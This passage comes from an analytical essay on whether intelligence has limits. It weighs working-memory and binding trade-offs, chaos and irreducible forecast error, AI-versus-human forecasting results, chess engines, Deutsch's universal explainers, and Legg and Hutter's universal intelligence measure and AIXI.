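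The last recommendation is sensible, because reaction times to lamps are little guide to medical diagnosis. The claim about intuition is weaker, because the lecture offers no experiment to support it. If intuition means good judgement without explicit reasoning, a trained neural network does something very similar when it picks a promising Go move. Hick's law is also a problem for keeping people in control. At 5 bits per second, choosing among 64 equally likely responses adds 1.2 seconds to a person's reaction time, which may be too slow for the emergencies in which a supervisor matters most.

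Roman Taraban, a psychologist at Texas Tech University, uses similar evidence in *Limits of Neural Computation in Humans and Machines* (2020) to argue against copying the brain at all. He points out that people hold only about seven chunks in short-term memory, forget and distort what they learn, and need thousands of hours of practice to become experts. Engineers who imitated the brain might reproduce these faults. That would be a good reason not to imitate it if the faults could be separated from the brain's strengths, but some psychologists think they can't be.

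### Why flexible thinking may limit capacity in any system

Frankland, Webb, Richard Lewis and Jonathan Cohen argue that Miller's results have a common cause after all. A mind that can cope with new situations reuses the same internal codes in many combinations, and these codes are hard to keep apart when several are active at once.

Suppose a system has to represent objects that can have any of 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 positions. If every combination has its own code, the system needs 1,000 codes and has to learn each one. If each colour, shape and position has its own code, 30 are enough, and they cover combinations the system has never seen. Cognitive scientists call this second scheme compositional. With a fourth feature that has 10 possible values, the first scheme would need 10,000 codes and the compositional scheme only 40.

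Ambiguity arises when there are two objects. A red square and a blue circle activate the codes for red, blue, square and circle, and so do a blue square and a red circle. The system needs another way to record which features go together, which is known as the binding problem. If the objects all differ in colour and shape, the number of possible pairings of colours with shapes grows from 2 for two objects to 24 for four and 5,040 for seven.

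A system can bind features by storing temporary links, such as one between red and square, but links that involve similar codes interfere with one another. Similar codes allow something learned about red berries to carry over to orange ones, but they also make it easier to confuse a red square with an orange one. Frankland and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between generalising well and handling many separate items at once, which they call the curse of generalization. Miller's experiments tested people on what similar codes make harder, which is keeping arbitrary new combinations distinct.

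In an earlier version of the work, Frankland, Webb and Cohen report that one model predicts people's classic error rates and response times in working-memory tasks and explains why people can count only a few objects at a glance. This is good evidence that the trade-off could produce the human limits, but weaker evidence that it does, because the model had to fit results psychologists already knew, and limited storage or imprecise neurons may also contribute.

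Frankland and colleagues suggest that the trade-off constrains any system, biological or artificial, and propose calling it Miller's Law. But the trade-off holds for a fixed coding capacity, so it doesn't imply that a machine must be limited to four objects or seven digits. A larger code can hold more items, and a system can also keep exact records alongside its flexible codes. A language model, for example, keeps a separate record of every token in its prompt and can copy out far more than seven random digits.

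Sims makes a similar claim about generalisation. Psychologists have found that the probability of people and animals treating two things as alike falls exponentially as the things become less similar. Sims derives this law for any system that minimises the harm from perceptual errors with a limited capacity to process information. The derivation explains the shape of the curve but doesn't determine how large the capacity limit should be.

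### Doing two things at once

Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and others have applied the same reasoning to multitasking. They treat each task as a route from one kind of input to one kind of response. Reading a word aloud connects words to speech, and pressing a button to report its ink colour connects colours to the hand. These tasks share neither input nor response, but they can still interfere with each other. People have also learned to name colours, so the internal code for colour feeds speech too. While someone uses that code to choose a button, the colour's name can interfere with saying the word.

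The Stroop effect shows how strong such interference can be. Xie and Alanwar report that in the original experiment, people took 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares but 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of words that spelled out different colours. Children who can't yet read show little of the effect.

Suppose two tasks conflict whenever the input of one also feeds the response of the other. A network with 10 inputs and 10 responses could connect each input only to a different response, and it could then perform all 10 tasks at once. If shared codes connected every input to every response, the network could perform 100 tasks, but only one at a time, because any two would conflict.

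Most networks lie between these extremes. Musslick, Cohen and colleagues found that artificial networks learn new tasks faster when they share representations between tasks, but become worse at doing those tasks simultaneously. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017; final version published by Giovanni Petri and colleagues in 2021) generalises the result. The maximum number of tasks a network can do in parallel grows in proportion to its size, but in realistic networks the expected number grows more slowly. Even modest sharing causes this.

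This result is mathematical and, like the tractable cognition thesis, applies to machines as well as brains. It could explain why a brain with billions of spare neurons still thinks about one thing at a time. People can avoid this limit for familiar tasks, such as driving while talking, because practice builds more separate routes. Avoiding it is easier for machines, since engineers can run ten copies of the fully shared network, each trained on all 100 tasks and working on a different one.

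### Binding failures in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, let researchers check whether machines with reusable codes make the same mistakes as people. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested leading models of the time on simple scenes. The models could describe complicated photographs but failed at counting small sets of objects, locating them and solving simple visual analogies.

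The models' mistakes resembled human ones. People find a red circle among blue circles almost at once, but take longer to find it among blue circles and red squares, because no single feature distinguishes it. The models likewise did worse as the number of objects grew when the target was defined by a combination of features. Campbell and colleagues compared them to people who get only a brief glimpse of a scene. With more time, people attend to one object after another, which keeps them from mixing up the objects' features.

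Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, describe binding failures as persisting in the next generation of models. They looked inside the models and found that the models link an object's features by using its position as a kind of label, whatever the object is. Errors arose when this labelling failed. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reported recovering information about which features belong together from the internal activity of vision models. If a model has this information but still answers wrongly, some of its errors come from failing to use it, and better training might fix them without a larger code.

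Other visual errors do not involve binding. Xie and Alanwar showed six vision-language models a marker on a line and text that gave a slightly different position for it. They varied how blurred the image was and how precise the text was. An ideal observer would give more weight to the more reliable source. The models adjusted in the right direction, but only by 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many answers copied the text.

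These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the 2024 tests. A high score wouldn't necessarily refute the theory, because a model that zooms in on one object after another, or writes a program to count them, is using the same remedy as a person who points at each object in turn. Stronger evidence against a tight general limit would be a model that processed dozens of unfamiliar objects in one pass and matched every feature to the right object, without separate codes for combinations of features.

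### Which limits look general

Most human capacity limits seem to combine a general constraint with a size or speed that is particular to people.

| Human limit | What looks general | What looks particular to people |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Reused codes interfere when several are active | A capacity of about four objects |
| Choice time | Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits | About 0.2 seconds per bit |
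| Throughput of behaviour | Every channel has a finite capacity | About 10 bits per second |
| Multitasking | Tasks that share codes conflict within one network | A single brain that nobody can copy |
| Learning | Less data requires stronger inductive biases | One lifetime of experience |
| Communication | Separate minds need a shared code | The speed of speech |

The evidence is strongest for the right-hand column, because ordinary computers already store more digits, respond faster and exchange data more quickly than any person. The first entry in the middle column is the most interesting for superintelligence, because it links a weakness to the flexibility that makes minds useful. If Frankland and colleagues are right, a more capable machine would still face a trade-off, but its designers could choose how to balance it and how much memory to use. They could also run many copies, but this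 helps less when a problem's steps depend on one another, because each copy must wait for the others' results.

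## How far the unpredictability of the world limits intelligence

A machine with unlimited memory and speed would still have to act in a world it could only partly predict. Some researchers think this unpredictability limits what any mind can achieve, and that people are already close to the limit on some important tasks. Such a limit would lie outside the mind, unlike those on working memory or reaction time, so better hardware or reasoning could not raise it.

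Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, ask how well a superintelligence with unlimited cognitive ability, bound only by the laws of physics, could predict the future. They point out that a task can leave little room to outperform people either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. They call the hard case a "low ceiling", and their main evidence that such tasks exist is chaos.

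### How chaos limits forecasts

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything, and could therefore predict the future with certainty. But a chaotic system can follow fixed laws exactly and still be unpredictable, because any error in measuring its starting state grows exponentially.

The logistic map, a simple formula that biologists have used to model animal populations, shows how this happens. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new one:

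next x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.300, the first four values are 0.840, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022, and the eighth is 0.448. Starting from 0.301, the eighth value is 0.719. The gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.271, or 271-fold, which is close to the 256-fold growth that eight doublings would give. On average, the error doubles at every step until it is as large as the whole range.

If errors double at each step, a forecaster who starts with an error e and can tolerate an error t can predict about log₂(t/e) steps ahead. With a tolerance of 0.25, an initial error of a thousandth gives about 8 steps, a millionth gives 18 and a billionth gives 28. Each thousandfold gain in precision adds only about ten steps.

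In *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the computer scientist Curry Guinn ran a similar experiment with the formula x² − 1.9, treating x as a position in metres and each step as a second. Measuring the starting position to within one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, gave a useful forecast for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extended the forecast to 74 seconds. Measuring it to the Planck length, which Guinn takes as the smallest measurable distance, made the forecast only 3.14 times as long as the original.

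Besides imprecise measurement, Heninger and Johnson list imperfect theories, rounding in calculations, outside disturbances, heat and quantum effects as sources of error. Forecasters can reduce some of these, but quantum uncertainty sets a minimum, which chaos can amplify to a visible scale.

Averages are often easier to predict than events. A rough measurement isn't enough to predict where the logistic map will be after 100 steps, but in the long run it spends a third of its time below 0.25. According to Heninger and Johnson, even averages can't be predicted in some chaotic systems, because the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

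### Noise and the information in the data

Many forecasts also have irreducible error, which remains even after the best use of all the available information. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out about an election, one candidate has a 70% chance of winning. We can score a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. The best possible forecast, 70%, has an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. The difference is so small that it takes a great many questions to tell perfect judgement from a noticeable mistake.

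How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. A person calling a coin toss can't beat 50%, but a forecaster with a camera that measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the thumb might.

By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, an analyst who learns about a fact X only through a signal Y can't get more information about X than Y contains. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a test for it gives the right answer nine times in ten. The result carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the patient is ill. A doctor and a computer that see only this result can each be right at most 90% of the time, however capable they are. More intelligence can't raise that limit, but more data can. With three independent tests of the same quality, either could be right 97.2% of the time by going with the majority.

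The theorem gives no reason to think that anyone has reached the limit. For example, a scan may contain signs of a tumour that no radiologist has learned to recognise.

### The claim that people are already near the limit

Guinn defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and choose actions that serve one's goals, and concludes that future machines may be only marginally better at this than people. The experiments show small returns to extra precision, but they don't support "marginally", because the best possible forecast still reached 3.14 times as far in one example and 5.6 times as far in another, which modelled three bodies moving under gravity. Guinn also concedes that small advantages can be valuable. A machine that could predict share prices five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading.

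Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, but put this down to speed, which they think matters in relatively few real tasks. In many other tasks, they argue, the irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, who may work in teams and use simple automated tools, at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They leave open how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as stating probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

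### Weather

Weather is a familiar example of chaos, and forecasters can check their predictions every day. Heninger and Johnson write that after about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Guinn cites research from 2019 that puts the limit on local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however much data anyone collects.

The logistic map has no such fixed limit, because extra precision always extends the forecast by a few more steps. In the atmosphere, however, errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Each finer level of detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total gain can stay finite however much detail is added.

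Forecasters have not yet reached that cap. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model for tropical cyclones, published in *Nature* in August. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would have taken about a decade at the pace of the past 20 years. It learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms.

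The model also needs data only on a grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than the grids traditional models use. Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength depended mainly on very fine detail, and the developers don't fully understand why their model does so well without it. By the data processing inequality, the coarse data must already have contained the information behind the extra day of warning, so part of the earlier limit on forecasts came from the methods rather than the atmosphere.

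The extra day of forecasting doesn't refute the 15-day limit. For the weather on a particular afternoon two months away, the seasonal average is already about as good a forecast as any mind could make.

### World events

Forecasting tournaments test Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction fairly directly, because people and AI systems assign probabilities to the same future events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. The *FutureEval Spring Results* explain the method. The two teams answered 99 shared questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question that turned out "yes", the bots' score was

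100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for six seasons. The last column converts each average into the chance the bots would typically have given the actual outcome when the professionals gave it 50%.

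| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still did well, and four of the ten outranked every bot.

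On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that it took less than 150 hours of work. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the scores of several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from theirs. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, many of which concern one-off events. But the superforecasters made their predictions in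 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with today's systems. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The human score is also uncertain. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the scoring, shows that only 57 resolved market questions count as much towards it as 521 questions generated from datasets.

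Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that they are now close.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no bot has clearly outperformed a team of top forecasters. Their explanation for it is less certain. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander proposes watching whether AI levels off at the standard of the best people, which would support the idea of a ceiling there, or keeps improving, which would count against it. Two seasons of near-ties are too few to tell which is happening.

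There is some evidence that good forecasters fall short of the limit. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most people were therefore far below what was achievable, and it would be a coincidence if the best few had reached the limit exactly. Among bots in the spring tournament, the top two combined did better than the top one alone, which shouldn't have happened if the top bot had already made full use of everything the other one knew.

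Persuasion is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that subjects in existing tests lose nothing by being persuaded, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus given to charity. Such tests can't show that AI could talk people into acting seriously against their own interests, or that human persuaders are near a limit. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says later results will probably prove both predictions wrong.

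### Chess

Chess has no noise and no hidden information, so the only obstacle is the enormous number of possible games. The best human rating ever is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, and computer rating lists put the strongest programs above 3600. A player rated D points below an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A gap of 700 points gives less than 0.02, or two draws and no wins in about 57 games. The exact gap is uncertain because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against one another, but no human champion could now expect to win a match against them.

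The share of drawn games gives some idea of how close chess programs are to perfect play. In 2018 Google DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match in which its program AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then among the strongest programs, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, programs near perfect play should draw often, though programs can also draw despite making mistakes too small to lose the game. Organisers of computer matches now often start games from lopsided positions because balanced ones produce so few wins.

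Guinn looked for a limit to the benefit of more computation by having the chess program Stockfish choose moves in 100 middlegame positions. Guinn compared these moves with the ones it chose after examining up to 2³⁴ board positions, which took about four hours per search. The program was about as likely to pick one of the best moves after examining 2²³ positions as after 2³⁰, a search 128 times larger. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, doubling the search changed its choice only about 5% of the time.

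Guinn takes this as a sign of diminishing returns to intelligence, but the levelling off began at about half a million positions, more than a person could examine in any game. The experiment also judged Stockfish's moves by its own deeper searches, so it couldn't detect better moves that the program would never choose. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish shows that better play was possible. AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so speed doesn't explain its win and may not fully explain why machines beat people.

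Mathematics, like chess, has no noise, and machines have recently surpassed people on some of its problems. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nobody can beat the odds in a fair lottery or forecast a distant day's weather better than the seasonal average does. In chess and cyclone forecasting, the best human efforts left a lot of room for improvement. It is still unclear whether the same is true of geopolitical forecasting.

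### Shaping events and gathering better data

An agent can control a system without predicting it far ahead. The logistic map shows this too. If x is exactly 0.75, the next value is also 0.75, but any small deviation roughly doubles at each step. An agent that measures x to within 0.001 and nudges it back towards 0.75 after every step can keep it within about 0.002 of that value indefinitely. Without the nudges, the same agent would lose track of x in about eight steps. Similarly, a person can balance a broom on one hand by repeatedly correcting its tilt, without knowing which way it will lean in ten seconds.

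Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important question about AI is its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A low limit on prediction doesn't imply an equally low limit on power. But controlling something requires measuring it often and influencing it strongly enough, and nobody can influence a hurricane that strongly. In politics and business, other people also resist. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

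Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to keep precise, long-term control over a person. There is evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks, but whether it makes the behaviour of the whole brain unpredictable is unsettled. Looser influence needs much less foresight. For example, an advertiser can send out a thousand versions of a message and keep whichever one works.

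Choosing between actions requires conditional forecasts, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that a test about a year earlier found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still rate them below top superforecasters. The best human forecasters may therefore keep an advantage in planning even where AI has overtaken them in ordinary prediction.

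An agent can also raise the limit on how well it can predict by gathering better data. Mantic, a British company, gives its forecasting AI specialised datasets that sit behind paywalls, and a machine with enough money could commission its own surveys or install its own sensors. Greater precision extends the forecast horizon of a chaotic system only slowly, but in an election a single well-designed poll can improve a forecast more than months of reasoning about old polls.

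## What would count as more than human intelligence, and whether machines have shown it

Chess programs beat every human player but can only play chess. A machine could beat people at everything and still do nothing that people couldn't do with more time. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine would be more intelligent or only faster. The question became pressing in 2026, when machines solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

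### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A dog's brain running a million times faster would probably never work out algebra, and a quality superintelligence would have an advantage over people comparable to the one people have over dogs.

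Wiedermann counts a machine as superintelligent only if it solves problems that people cannot solve even in principle, which excludes the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. Physics seems to rule out such a machine. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that any intelligent machine is a physical device, that quantum computers can simulate any quantum system, and that Turing machines can simulate quantum computers, though sometimes exponentially more slowly. A more intelligent machine could at most solve problems with fewer resources.

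But a difference in the amount of computation needed can amount to a difference in quality. In the earlier example, a system that tried every combination would have needed vastly faster hardware to keep up with one that discarded bad options early. Most people would call the selective system cleverer, although the exhaustive one could eventually compute everything it does.

### Whether people can already understand everything

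David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any being could be more intelligent than people in kind. On his view people are universal explainers, able to understand any explanation that any other being could understand. He gives the argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*:

1. The brain can run any computable program, given enough time and memory.
2. The only hardware limits on people are therefore speed and memory.
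3. People can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Special hardware for a particular concept or feeling would itself be a kind of computer. Someone born without the part of the brain needed for love, for example, could use an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain.

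The astronomer Martin Rees thinks extraterrestrials might understand things that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch replies that extra hardware would close any such gap. He accepts that there are practical limits, and mentions travelling salesman problems that nobody could solve within the age of the universe.

Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Deutsch, objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people can't total a bank deposit slip, and that it seems odd to think they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch attributed such differences to "software", meaning what people have learned and want to learn. An English speaker who never learns Mandarin has nothing wrong with their brain. Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate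 at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some trait nobody has thought to measure might lead both sets of parents to treat the twins alike.

That explanation seems strained, but the evidence from twins doesn't refute the main argument, because differences in IQ could come from differences in speed and memory, which Deutsch allows. The third step is more vulnerable. A notebook adds memory, but its owner can read it at only a few dozen bits per second. Adding memory that someone could think with would mean rebuilding the brain. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes the related objection that every brain's memory is finite, which limits the theories it can entertain, and that this is in effect a limit on quality.

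Deutsch may well be right about what people could understand with unlimited help. But if people need a machine's own hardware to keep up with it, that doesn't show that unaided people are its equals. Deutsch also distinguishes AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thinks would be a person. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin) summarizes a talk in which he claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. On his view, a machine could solve many problems without creating any explanations.

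### The best program of a given size

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares asking whether intelligence has an upper bound to asking whether strength does, since both come in many forms. But for a fixed amount of computation, he says, "there is some smartest one". His example is a budget of 10⁴⁰ operations, as many as Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could perform in a second. There are only finitely many ways to spend that budget, so at least one is best by any given standard.

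The same reasoning works for small programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs that are 1,000 bits long. If each gets a million steps to take a test, at least one will get the top score. Running them all to find it would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps, so a maximum can exist without anyone being able to find it.

Christiano thinks intelligence probably has no maximum if computation is unlimited. He says an agent with one goal in one place does have a best possible way to act, but to find it, the agent would almost certainly have to simulate every universe it might be in, which would be far too slow for any physical machine.

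### A score for every possible agent

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to people, animals and machines. They compared psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To make this exact, they describe an agent that acts and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Many games and puzzles fit this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

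The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total can't exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer program could produce. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. There are infinitely many environments, so it would be impossible to weight them all equally.

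Legg and Hutter prefer simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct, so they implicitly test whether people use Occam's razor.

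Two of their environments show how the scoring works. In both, the agent has two buttons, A and B, and the rounds are numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

- **Alternation.** The agent earns 2⁻ᵏ in round k if it presses a different button from last time, and nothing otherwise. Switching every round earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2.
- **Slide.** At the bottom of a playground slide, A means rest and earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. B means climb and earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down whatever it presses and earns 2⁻ᵏ for that round. Resting forever earns 1/16, and climbing at every chance earns 1/3.

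Suppose the shortest program for alternation is 10 bits long and the one for the slide is 12 bits. Alternation then counts four times as much as the slide. The table gives the combined scores of three agents, with the slide's weight set to 1. It leaves out what the last two agents would lose while learning the rules.

| Agent | Alternation | Slide | Combined, alternation counts 4 times | Combined, slide counts 4 times |
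|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Maximises the next reward | 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.06 | 0.75 |
| Maximises the next two rewards | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.83 |

The full measure adds infinitely many more environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it plays one complex game superbly but can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. A very basic learning program would score higher.

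Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. This is hard to test because no program can compute K(μ) in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that a practical test is "not straightforward" to build. A test can generate environments at random and average an agent's results, but a finite sample can't include every environment in the definition.

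By this measure, a speed superintelligence is no more intelligent than the mind it copies, because speed of thought doesn't affect the score. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that needs a century for each move scores as well as one that makes the same moves in a microsecond each. Learning in fewer rounds does help, because total reward is limited and an agent may use up its chances while it experiments.

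The measure's use of Occam's razor has also drawn objections. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to simplicity. The weights given to different environments matter a lot for judging real machines, because success in games that a very short program can describe is weak evidence of how well an agent would run a hospital.

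### The perfect agent that no computer can run

Hutter had already defined an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. At each turn, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, works through all possible futures and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Its score is still below 1, because some environments give zero reward whatever the agent does.

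No computer can run AIXI, because its calculations depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. Legg and Hutter note that even if Kolmogorov complexity were computable, working through all the possible futures would be infeasible. AIXI is therefore an upper bound on intelligence that no machine or person can reach, provided that both can compute only what a Turing machine can.

Computable agents can nevertheless come as close to the bound as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with an agent that looks up AIXI's first moves in a table and then repeats one action forever. If the table covers enough moves, the later rewards hardly matter. But with ten possible observations per turn, covering 100 turns takes about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Like the advice in Wiedermann's argument, the table exists, but there is no general procedure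 for filling it in.

### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, depends on which universal Turing machine runs the program, just as the length of a text depends on its language. Switching machines changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, but they had no proof.

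The table above shows why the choice can matter. Which of the two environments gets the two extra bits determines whether an agent that always presses B beats one that maximises its next reward.

Leike and Hutter give an extreme example, a reference machine that puts most of the weight on one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. The rule can be almost any policy, including "do nothing", and an agent that follows it scores very close to the maximum on this machine. An AIXI that takes its weights from such a machine never breaks the rule, because it expects to get no reward afterwards, so it never finds out whether another policy would earn more. Measured with the original machine, it can score close to the minimum.

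Leike and Hutter regard these reference machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that each machine can translate the other's programs with few extra bits isn't enough, because if the tolerance is one part in a thousand, the rigged machine can run any of the original's programs with ten extra bits. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

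Weights would be unnecessary for calling a machine superhuman if it did at least as well as people in every environment and better in some. In the table, the agent that looks two rewards ahead beats the other two in this sense, so it comes first under either weighting. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats any other in this way when every computable environment is included, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does. A claim that a machine is more intelligent than people therefore has to specify, at least roughly, which tasks matter.

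### Why powerful predictors must be complex

In 2006 Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can come close to AIXI at prediction, even though AIXI takes only a few lines to define. A predictor here is a program that reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Any predictor P can be turned into a program that generates a sequence P always gets wrong. The program runs P to predict the next bit, writes down the opposite, gives P that bit, and repeats. It needs only a few instructions beyond P itself, so the sequence is hardly more complex than P. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

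Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 eventually gets every bit right on a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. Legg also shows that a predictor about n + 2 log₂ n bits long can learn every sequence up to complexity n. For n equal to a million, the extra term is only about 40 bits. But this predictor has to contain the exact number of programs up to n bits long that produce output forever, and no general procedure can compute that number.

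The theorem applies to brains and machines alike. It implies that no predictor is best, in the precise sense that for any predictor, a more complex one can learn something it can't. It is little help in judging where people stand. The earlier estimate of the brain's wiring, 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would put the human limit very high, and a machine with more storage could have a higher one. People also don't need to predict every sequence, just as a traveller doesn't need to solve every travelling salesman problem.

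Legg also found that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity. People might build a very powerful predictor without being able to prove how powerful it is.

### Four mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to look for more than human ability, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who finds it. Four results from 2026 test Wang's 2011 comment that no AI can solve a problem that humans have not already solved.

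In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder (2026) reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The problem is to place n points in a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 square grid has 180 such pairs. In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs could grow as points are added. The proof, which nine outside mathematicians verified, shows that some arrangements exceed that limit. The result contradicts Wang's comment, but not Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine finds.

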